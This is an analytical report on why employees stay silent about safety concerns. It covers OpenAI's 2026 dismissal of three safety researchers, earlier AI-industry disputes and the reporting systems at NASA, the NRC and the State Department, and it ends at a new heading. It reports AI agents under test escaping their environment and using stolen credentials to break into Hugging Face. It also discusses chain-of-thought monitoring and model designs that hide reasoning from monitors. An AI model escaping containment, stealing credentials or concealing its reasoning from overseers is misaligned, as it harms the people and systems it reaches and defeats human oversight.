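Frightened employees may lie even in an anonymous survey, but researchers can ask about silence in a way that hides each person's answer. They give half the staff a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many are true. The other half get the same list plus a fifth statement, "I kept quiet about a safety concern this year." If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 per cent of staff kept quiet. The method needs many people. With 200 in each group and a typical spread of answers, the estimate could easily be wrong by 20 percentage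 points, and with 2,000 in each it could still be wrong by six.

Companies could also estimate how many problems go unreported by comparing staff reports with the findings of independent auditors. Suppose staff report 30 problems in a year, and auditors checking the same work find 40, including 10 that staff had already reported. Staff reported a quarter of the problems that the auditors found. If they reported a quarter of all problems, there were about 120 in total and 90 went unreported. Staff will not have noticed some of those 90, so the auditors would have to interview staff to find out how many they noticed but did not report. The estimate will be too low if staff and auditors both tend to find the most obvious problems.

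Researchers could isolate the effect of shares on safety reporting by studying what happens when employees become free to sell them. Suppose that before a company goes public, long-serving staff and new recruits each make four safety reports per 100 people a year. Afterwards, the long-serving staff, most of whose shares have vested, make seven, while the recruits, who still have most of theirs to lose, make five. The difference suggests that freedom from the financial risk added about two reports per 100 people. Researchers would need to include people who left, since some of the long-serving staff who cared most about safety might sell their shares and resign instead of reporting.

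## Disputes between AI companies and staff who raised concerns

AI companies do not admit to dismissing people for raising safety concerns. When such a dispute becomes public, the company usually gives another reason, such as a leak, and the critic calls it a pretext. The most thoroughly documented case is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to Common Dreams.

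### What the three researchers wanted

Since late 2024 OpenAI has released reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People can read this chain of thought to find out why a model did something, for instance whether it planned to cheat on a test. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that urged companies to preserve people's ability to check models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A model that did more of its thinking without writing it down might be more capable, but its developers would find it harder to notice when it misbehaved.

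In the summer of 2026 some AI workers were discussing designs of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal chat channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt, and sent him a version without company secrets.

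By his own account, Korbak had been warning for months that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes how, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak objected internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

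Korbak and Balesni therefore both had OpenAI's permission to talk to the same outsider about subjects close to its most valuable secrets. OpenAI says its rules on sensitive information were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that nobody had run such an investigation before and that the company was still developing its policies while they worked.

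Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter adopted. She thought AI development was moving too fast.

All three had also expressed alarm in public, and OpenAI had tolerated this for a while. Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so. The blogger Zvi collected this and similar posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

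### The search for a leak

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began to look for the source, and its investigators questioned several employees, including the three researchers. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators saw on the phones that some of the researchers had set these messages to disappear.

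A week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. In a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information, but not of being the source of that article. In their letter, the researchers argued they had no reason to leak, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a careless remark.

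The disappearing messages were weaker evidence of leaking if many innocent people use them. Suppose investigators thought an employee had a 10 per cent chance of being a leaker, and that 90 per cent of leakers would use disappearing messages. Finding such messages would raise that chance to 67 per cent if 5 per cent of innocent employees used them, but only to 14 per cent if 60 per cent did. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley, which would make the 60 per cent assumption more realistic. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

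The setting has also made the dispute harder to resolve, because if the deleted messages were harmless, the researchers can no longer use them to prove it.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter on 9 October in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full. They wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. They did not describe the breach, because OpenAI generally keeps individual employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went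 beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers have described the reasons OpenAI gave them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
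| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She once had the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it |

Wang said she accidentally opened one sensitive email because messages to the executive appeared in her own inbox, and that she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected to what Wang did with the email, but Wang says she never shared its contents.

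If Wang's account is complete, her colleagues would learn from her dismissal to hide such mistakes, as some hospital staff did in Edmondson's study. But the episode may be only a small part of OpenAI's case against her.

Korbak said nobody gave him reasons in writing or told him which of his statements to METR was wrong. He believes OpenAI dismissed him for his warnings about monitoring. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". In their letter the three also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

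The two sides may be arguing partly about different things. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising a concern, while Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI punished them for how they worked with outsiders on their concerns. If OpenAI decided that Korbak had told METR too much, its managers could sincerely see his disclosures as a breach of confidentiality. He could just as sincerely see them as doing his job properly, since METR can't find a problem if nobody is allowed to show it the relevant records.

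The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other groups would assess its models. However, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three researchers thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised.

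### Was the reason a pretext?

The usual tests for a pretext compare how an employer treated similar breaches, how it found this one, when it began to criticise the employee, what reasons it recorded and who made the decision. None of them settles this case yet:

| Test | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breaches | Investigators questioned other employees too | What the others had done, and whether they kept their jobs |
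| How OpenAI found the breach | The inquiry followed a leak to a journalist | Whether it covered everyone who knew the leaked facts |
| Earlier criticism | OpenAI trusted Korbak with a sensitive role that summer | Reviews and any previous warnings |
| Recorded reasons | OpenAI has consistently cited the handling of information | The investigators' findings, and which rule each person broke |
| Who decided | The head of safety gave Korbak the news | Whether anyone independent reviewed the evidence |

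The second and third tests give OpenAI some support. It had a real leak to investigate, and a company that already wanted to get rid of Korbak for his opinions would have been unwise to make him METR's main contact. But OpenAI may have become less tolerant after METR published its report in late August and attention to the attack grew.

OpenAI's explanation has stayed the same, but this helps the company less on the fourth test than it seems to, because "mishandling sensitive information" could describe anything from using the wrong app to handing over the design of a model.

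Their supporters find it suspicious that all three dismissed employees were prominent critics. Suppose 40 employees regularly talked to outside safety groups and eight of them were prominent critics. The chance of picking three critics at random from the 40 would be about 0.6 per cent. But the leak concerned the readability of models' reasoning, and these critics specialised in it. If only ten people knew the leaked details and eight of them were critics, the chance would be about 47 per cent. The coincidence is therefore weak evidence unless we know how OpenAI chose its suspects.

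OpenAI had also shown that criticism alone did not lead to dismissal. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But signing was comparatively safe, so we can't infer from it how OpenAI treats someone who wants METR to see more.

On the available evidence, the leak inquiry probably led to the dismissals, and the researchers' contact with outsiders probably made them suspects. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have forgiven the same conduct in employees who caused it less trouble. An independent reviewer with the investigators' file and a list of comparable cases could probably answer this in a few days.

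### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit by California

On 29 October Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked for much of this information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that they sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

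A letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer by late November, and the three researchers do not appear to have sued. A lawsuit could force both sides to produce documents, but the researchers may have decided that it would cost too much or that they would lose.

Casar had already been pressing OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and on 2 September he called its reply to an earlier letter insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that Astra was harder to audit than earlier models. Politicians had raised both of the researchers' main concerns before the dismissals. This could have made OpenAI more anxious about what its staff told outsiders, whether or not it had a valid reason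 to dismiss these three.

In their October letter, the House Democrats also cited a New York Times report about two other OpenAI employees. Months before the attack, these employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

If this report is accurate, the case closely resembles that of the engineer with the log file, because the warning reached people who could act and they put the schedule first. On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring system flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the records. Better monitoring might therefore have made a difference in July. But the people who built the new system knew what the attack looked like, unlike the executives who heard the warning.

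California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

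OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the company's spokesman said the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations. The case centres on the attack, but if the suit goes ahead, the state's lawyers may obtain records of what OpenAI's executives knew and how they responded to their staff.

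### Earlier disputes at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and criticised the company in an email to colleagues. Google said it was accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

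Google said it acted because the paper ignored relevant research and parts of her email were unsuitable for a manager. Both sides agree that she objected to the order and that Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. They disagree about whether managers were judging the paper's quality or suppressing an unwelcome conclusion. AIWI includes the case in its collection and says it led to changes in Google's internal policies after employees organised in her support.

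Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI in 2024 is the closest precedent for the dismissals of 2026. He worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation into alleged leaks.

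Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal from OpenAI. Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo about what he saw as the company's terrible cybersecurity, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for sending it to the board after a major security incident. By his account, the company then searched for a reason to dismiss him and found a document he had shared externally, which he says contained nothing confidential. He also says OpenAI told him he would have kept his job if he had not written the memo.

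An OpenAI spokeswoman later denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. If someone at OpenAI did tell him that they had, that would be much stronger evidence of a pretext than anything the three researchers have reported, but the only source for this claim is his own account.

His case may also explain why OpenAI told the three so little, since a detailed reason for a dismissal gives the employee something to dispute. A vague reason protects the company whether it is hiding retaliation or respecting privacy, so the lack of detail is not good evidence of either.

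Several former employees consider the dismissals part of a pattern at OpenAI. But a company that enforces strict secrecy rules fairly would also dismiss people for leaks more than once, and employees who work with outside safety groups have more chances to break those rules. The former employees' claim is more convincing if OpenAI keeps employees who leak for reasons unrelated to safety.

Aschenbrenner also stood out because he had refused to sign the November 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, which roughly 95 per cent of staff signed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* lists eight people known for their safety concerns who had left OpenAI by May 2024, and at least four appear not to have signed. When nearly everyone signs, managers can easily see who did not. However, those who refused may already have distrusted the company's leaders and so been more likely to leave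 anyway.

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that the company's image generator could produce violent and sexual pictures, and reported this internally in late 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. When he got no answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In 2024 he wrote to US senators and to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

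Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns, and later blocked some of the prompts that had produced harmful pictures. In March 2026 AIWI still listed Jones as a Microsoft employee, so someone can complain to a regulator about their employer's AI product and keep their job. It may have helped that outsiders could check his claims by typing the same prompts, and that he did not have to reveal how the model worked.

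Companies can silence staff without dismissing them. AIWI lists reports that OpenAI suppressed internal research on AI's negative economic effects while publishing more favourable work. In late 2025 several people told *WIRED* that the company had become more reluctant to publish negative findings. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, complained in an internal message that his team risked becoming an advocacy arm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, and OpenAI said it had expanded its economists' work.

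Cunningham's concern had reached senior managers, and at least two economists had left. That doesn't establish that OpenAI held back any particular finding because it was unfavourable. Companies also decline to publish studies because they are weak, and outsiders would need to read the unpublished studies to tell which reason applied. Outsiders could at least compare the shares of favourable and unfavourable drafts that the company published, ideally after independent economists had judged the drafts' quality without knowing which had been published.

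OpenAI also faced criticism in February 2026 for dismissing a safety executive. The campaign group Demand Progress's press release *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) emphasises her earlier warning that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The order of events alone does not show that her warning led to her dismissal.

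### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left his job before he criticised his employer in public. He had worked on how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on social media on 7 September 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing to build powerful AI first because they thought their rivals would be less careful.

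Hirschman would have expected managers to learn little from a resignation, but Coxon told the public why he was leaving. Two senior researchers who still worked at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, then publicly confirmed some of what he had said. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Granovetter's model would predict something like these public confirmations, since it is easier to speak once somebody else has. But Hubinger and Marks were not taking the same risk as Korbak, because they were discussing general dangers that their chief executive also acknowledged.

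Coxon's decision also shows how one employee's openness can encourage another. He told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which Korbak had helped investigate, had alarmed him. A few weeks after the report came out, leaders at both companies were endorsing the idea of pacing AI development.

An employee who stays silent until shortly before a public share sale may profit from the company he criticises. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in November, as Anthropic prepared to go public, Coxon pledged to donate his equity. The pledge makes it harder to accuse him of wanting both to criticise the company and to profit from it, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger.

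Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability need not conflict, partly because more powerful models tend to follow their users' intentions better. It is unclear whether Coxon first took a specific concern to his managers, so his case does not show that Anthropic's internal channels failed or that the company retaliated against him. Anthropic also lost an internal critic when Coxon left, since he can no longer argue with his managers in meetings, as Hubinger and Marks still can, and has to make his case from outside.

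### AIWI's collection of 22 cases

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases in AI and technology and has published 22 that concern AI safety or frontier companies. Six involve named people, including Gebru, Jones and Kokotajlo, and the other 16 involve anonymous sources. AIWI last updated the collection in March 2026, before Wang, Korbak and Balesni were dismissed.

Four of the six named people first raised their concerns inside the company and later went outside. The collection lists the other two, Kokotajlo and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, as raising concerns only externally. AIWI concludes that people usually go outside when internal channels fail. This may be true, but the collection includes only cases that became public, so it leaves out concerns that companies resolved privately, such as when a manager listened to an engineer and repeated a test.

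AIWI also reports that all six named cases had an impact on the company. However, it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as an impact, and almost any case that reaches the newspapers brings scrutiny. Stronger results are less common. AIWI credits Kokotajlo and Haugen with significantly influencing new laws, and Jones with changes to a product. In another case, Google dropped a product after Jack Poulson and other employees protested that governments could use it for surveillance.

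AIWI invited the whistleblowers to review their case studies but did not ask the companies for comment. This is reasonable for a collection meant to encourage other insiders, who might learn from how earlier whistleblowers coped, but it is a problem if readers use the cases to decide who was right. For instance, a reader who read only Gebru's account would not learn why Google says it rejected her paper.

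The number of cases depends on what counts as a case. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in late 2025 that it knew of no new whistleblower or retaliation incidents at OpenAI since that summer. AIWI lists six anonymous OpenAI cases between March 2025 and February 2026. The periods overlap only partly, but much of the difference is probably because AIWI counts anonymous disclosures to the press.

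The institute also lists some disputes that are not among AIWI's published cases. One concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive. A British member of parliament said Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order against disparaging Meta, and Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Neither list is a random sample of disputes, so combining them would not show how often AI companies retaliate.

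### Other explanations for the same events

Many of these events look like examples of the mechanisms in earlier sections, but most also have another plausible explanation:

| Mechanism | Event that fits it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | OpenAI executives told staff worried about monitoring that tests had to move fast | They weighed the warning and misjudged the risk |
| Rule-breaking as a pretext | OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and later the three researchers over information | It would have dismissed anyone for the same breaches |
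| Chilling effect | Korbak's former colleagues told him they were afraid | They were nervous for a few weeks and still report problems |
| Absorbing dissent | OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations | It did agree, and its objection was to their conduct |

Future behaviour could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If OpenAI sincerely agreed with the researchers, it should be willing to delay or redesign a model whose reasoning people can't follow, even if a competitor gains. If the dismissals had a lasting chilling effect, its safety staff should share less with METR and report fewer problems than they otherwise would. Any count of reports would have to exclude those the three researchers used to make.

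Single cases are more useful for disproving claims that something always happens. Jones still worked at Microsoft two years after he complained to a regulator, so employees who speak out do not always lose their jobs. If the reports are accurate, the warning about monitoring shows that an AI company's executives can hear a relevant concern months before an accident and still fail to prevent it.

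## Reporting systems built to protect candour

The engineer could report her discovery only to people inside her company, and the most powerful of them wanted the launch to go ahead. Some industries and government bodies give employees another route. Three in the United States have each operated for more than 45 years: a NASA reporting system for pilots, a formal process for objections at the nuclear regulator, and a channel that lets diplomats write directly to the Secretary of State's office.

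### Why pilots tell NASA about their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

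The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, started a reporting programme the following year. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency soon asked NASA to run the programme because it recognised that pilots would not trust a regulator that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience read a pilot's report within five working days, and may telephone the pilot to clear up details. NASA then sends back the strip of the form with the pilot's name on it, deletes its own record of the name and destroys the original report, so NASA can't later reveal who wrote it.

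The strip is also the pilot's receipt. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

- He broke the rule by accident.
- The incident involved no crime or accident and did not show that he was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent the report within 10 days.

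A federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

Nobody has to answer a report, and NASA has no power to fix the problems reported. It sends alerts to people who can fix them, and publishes reports without names in a database and a monthly newsletter. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on some confusing pavement and move it closer to the runway.

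The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The volume of reports suggests that many pilots trust the system, though the waiver also gives them a selfish reason to report, and the count doesn't measure how many were too afraid to do so. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about statistics based only on how often something appears in the reports.

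NASA can't study every report closely either. InvestigateWest found that its staff fully processed only 20 per cent of them, and the system's director said its funding had been flat since 1997.

A hazard can also appear in the reports for years without anyone removing it. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there to ASRS. In its preliminary report, the National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had the power to restrict the helicopters but didn't use it until after the crash.

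The FAA may have a wider problem with using its data. A government audit quoted in AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* found that the agency "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing cases in which something strays onto a runway.

### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its own system in 1980, the year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. It lets employees and contractors file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO), a formal objection to a position the agency has already adopted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the steps:

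1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers first.
2. She submits a form that explains the agency's position, her own, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind.
3. A programme manager screens the form and may try to arrange a quick agreement.
4. A panel, normally of three people, investigates. She can suggest members, and nobody with authority over her should serve on it.
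5. A senior manager reads the panel's report, makes a decision and gives her the reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
6. She can appeal to a more senior official, though a contractor can't.

Before investigating, the panel writes a summary of the issues and asks her to agree to it. This step would have made it harder for the engineer's warning to turn into "a versioning question". The panel is also supposed to ignore her possible motives. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that she can nominate only one of the three panel members, so the other two can outvote her nominee.

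The process is slow. The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and settle any appeal within another 77, nearly ten months in all. Afterwards, the employee can ask the agency to publish the case file, with or without her name.

*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent channels at six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) filed about three Differing Professional Opinions (DPOs) a year between 2010 and 2018. They used non-concurrence, a simpler process for objecting to draft decisions, about 15 times a year. Some objections worked. In 2019 an employee appealed after the NRC rejected his objection about reactor fuel. The agency then clarified its policies, and a senior official thanked him.

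But many people who objected thought they had suffered for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three-quarters of them said they received poor performance reviews afterwards and 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The NRC's inspector general confirmed several of the claims about poor reviews.

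Some of the most striking figures come from very few people. The Project On Government Oversight reports that every respondent to a 2016 survey of DPO users had experienced negative consequences. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, noticed that the result for every question in that survey was either 0 or 100 per cent, so there may have been only one respondent. He estimates that nine people answered the 2013 survey, so the 89 per cent who said their panel had worked promptly were probably eight people.

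Surveys of all NRC staff are more reliable, since nearly 80 per cent typically respond. In 2015, 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone who received a negative reaction in the past year. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, only 15 per cent would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion (DPO), though some of the others may have preferred a less drastic route.

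Raymond Gallucci, a scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, filed three differing professional opinions. By his account, the agency then left him off projects on which he was its expert. He reported to the inspector general that the refusal of a travel request might be retaliation, but said the inspector general declined to investigate.

Another employee, Lawrence Criscione, had more reason to distrust that office. After he sent Congress an unclassified report about the danger to a reactor downstream of a large dam, the inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for alleged computer fraud. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job.

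### Writing to the Secretary of State's office

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971. The Secretary of State, William Rogers, had not been getting accurate information about Vietnam, and leaks were increasing across the government. Any American citizen the department employs directly can send criticism to the policy planning staff in the Secretary's office. The staff usually reply within 60 days, but they don't have to investigate the criticism or address its substance.

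Apart from a surge in the late 1970s, diplomats have used the channel only five to ten times a year. Some former officials at agencies with such channels told Project On Government Oversight that low use may mean employees are comfortable disagreeing in other ways. But Joseph Cassidy, a retired diplomat, said he had advised a colleague not to use the channel unless the matter was "the issue of her career", because using it repeatedly could make her look disloyal. Thomson saw officials who doubted the Vietnam War saving up their influence in the same way.

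Cassidy had used it himself about five years after the invasion of Iraq, to criticise the American embassy's political strategy there. He remembers hearing that someone had raised his message at a National Security Council meeting, but not receiving a formal reply. Long afterwards, members of the planning staff told him informally that it had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Senior officials had heard the criticism and carried on, much as they had with George Ball's objections.

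Department policy forbids retaliation, but the penalty for it can be light. In 1994 two diplomats in Dublin used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, which their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported. The inspector general confirmed that she had retaliated against them. The Secretary of State reprimanded her, but she kept her post.

Nobody can say how common this is, because the department does not publish figures on how many users feel punished, and its inspector general does not track which retaliation complaints involve the channel. As of May 2020, the two most recent such complaints the inspector general knew of dated from 2014 and 2015, and investigators had substantiated neither.

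The public also sees very little of what diplomats write. In 1975 a House committee demanded a message in which Thomas Boyatt had criticised American policy on Cyprus. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the committee to accept a mixture of several memos instead. The State Department published the original more than 30 years later, after losing a lawsuit. A former ambassador pointed out that people may not write the truth if they fear it will become public, which is a reason for some secrecy. But without publication, outsiders can't tell whether anyone answered the criticism.

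### Which obstacles the three systems remove

A warning can run into four obstacles, and each system removes some of them better than others:

| Obstacle | NASA's system for pilots | The NRC's process | The Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Deletes names and waives many penalties | Bans reprisals and allows a go-between | Bans reprisals |
| Futility | Publishes lessons, but promises no action | Gives a reasoned decision and a chance to appeal | Usually sends a reply, which may restate the policy |
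| Softening on the way up | Sends reports straight to expert analysts | Asks the author to agree a summary | Skips every layer of management |
| Being heard and ignored | Lets outsiders search the reports | May publish the case file | Offers little protection |

NASA's system is best at reducing people's fear of reporting problems, while the NRC's is best at countering the belief that reporting is futile. The Dissent Channel mainly stops managers from softening a message. None of the three can force a reluctant official to act.

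Two other processes make it harder to ignore a critic. After losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA began to let staff contest a decision before it became final. Managers usually put the decision on hold during the dispute. A manager who goes ahead anyway has to accept responsibility for the risk, so the head of a launch can no longer avoid knowing about that risk. At the Department of Energy, a manager needs a senior official's approval to depart from a review panel's recommendations.

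### Anonymous and confidential reports

An anonymous report hides its author from everyone, while a confidential one lets at least one trusted person know who wrote it. NASA's system keeps a report confidential while analysts may still need to call the pilot, then makes it anonymous by deleting the name. The NRC does not accept anonymous differing professional opinions, but a manager can submit one on an employee's behalf and carry messages between the employee and the panel.

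Anonymity makes it harder to punish the author, but also harder to ask her which log file she means or to tell her that someone has repeated the test. A manager who wants to drop the matter can say that the report is too vague. The engineer valued a new run at 100 and avoiding retaliation at 80, so some invented probabilities show how this could affect her:

| How she reports | Chance of a new run | Chance of retaliation | Average gain | Average loss | Her choice |
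|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under her own name | 5% | 10% | 5 | 8 | Silence |
| Anonymously | 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.6 | Silence |
| Through a go-between | 5% | 4% | 5 | 3.2 | Speak |

In this example, anonymity removes most of the danger, but she stays silent because it also makes her report less likely to work. The go-between is better because somebody can ask her follow-up questions. If investigators could check an anonymous report without her help, its chance of success might rise to 2 per cent, and she would then send it.

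Neither method works well in a small team. Even a go-between could hardly hide the engineer's identity, because so few people had opened the file. She would be safer if an auditor also checked log files at random, because then her manager could not be sure an employee had reported the problem.

### Companies with busier hotlines

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined whether internal reporting systems help companies. NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for other businesses, gave them records of more than a million reports from American public companies. They measured how much a company's system was used mainly by the number of reports it received, adjusting for differences such as company size.

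Companies that used their reporting systems more had fewer legal problems. A one-standard-deviation increase in use, roughly the difference between an average company and one with heavier use than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over three years. Heavy use of a hotline is therefore not necessarily a bad sign, and neither were the high error counts in Edmondson's well-led hospital teams.

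This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports a year per 1,000 employees and face four lawsuits each, while badly run companies receive 10 reports and face six. Companies with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Stubben and Welch could adjust for a company's size, but the decency of its managers is much harder to measure.

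The bias could also make a hotline's benefit look smaller than it is, because misconduct leads to both reports and lawsuits. A company with many offices could test this by promoting its hotline in a random half of them and comparing later legal claims between the two groups.

Lawsuits are also a poor measure of the dangers that worry AI safety staff. A company could release an untested model, harm nobody for two years by luck, and never face a claim.

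### What AI companies could copy

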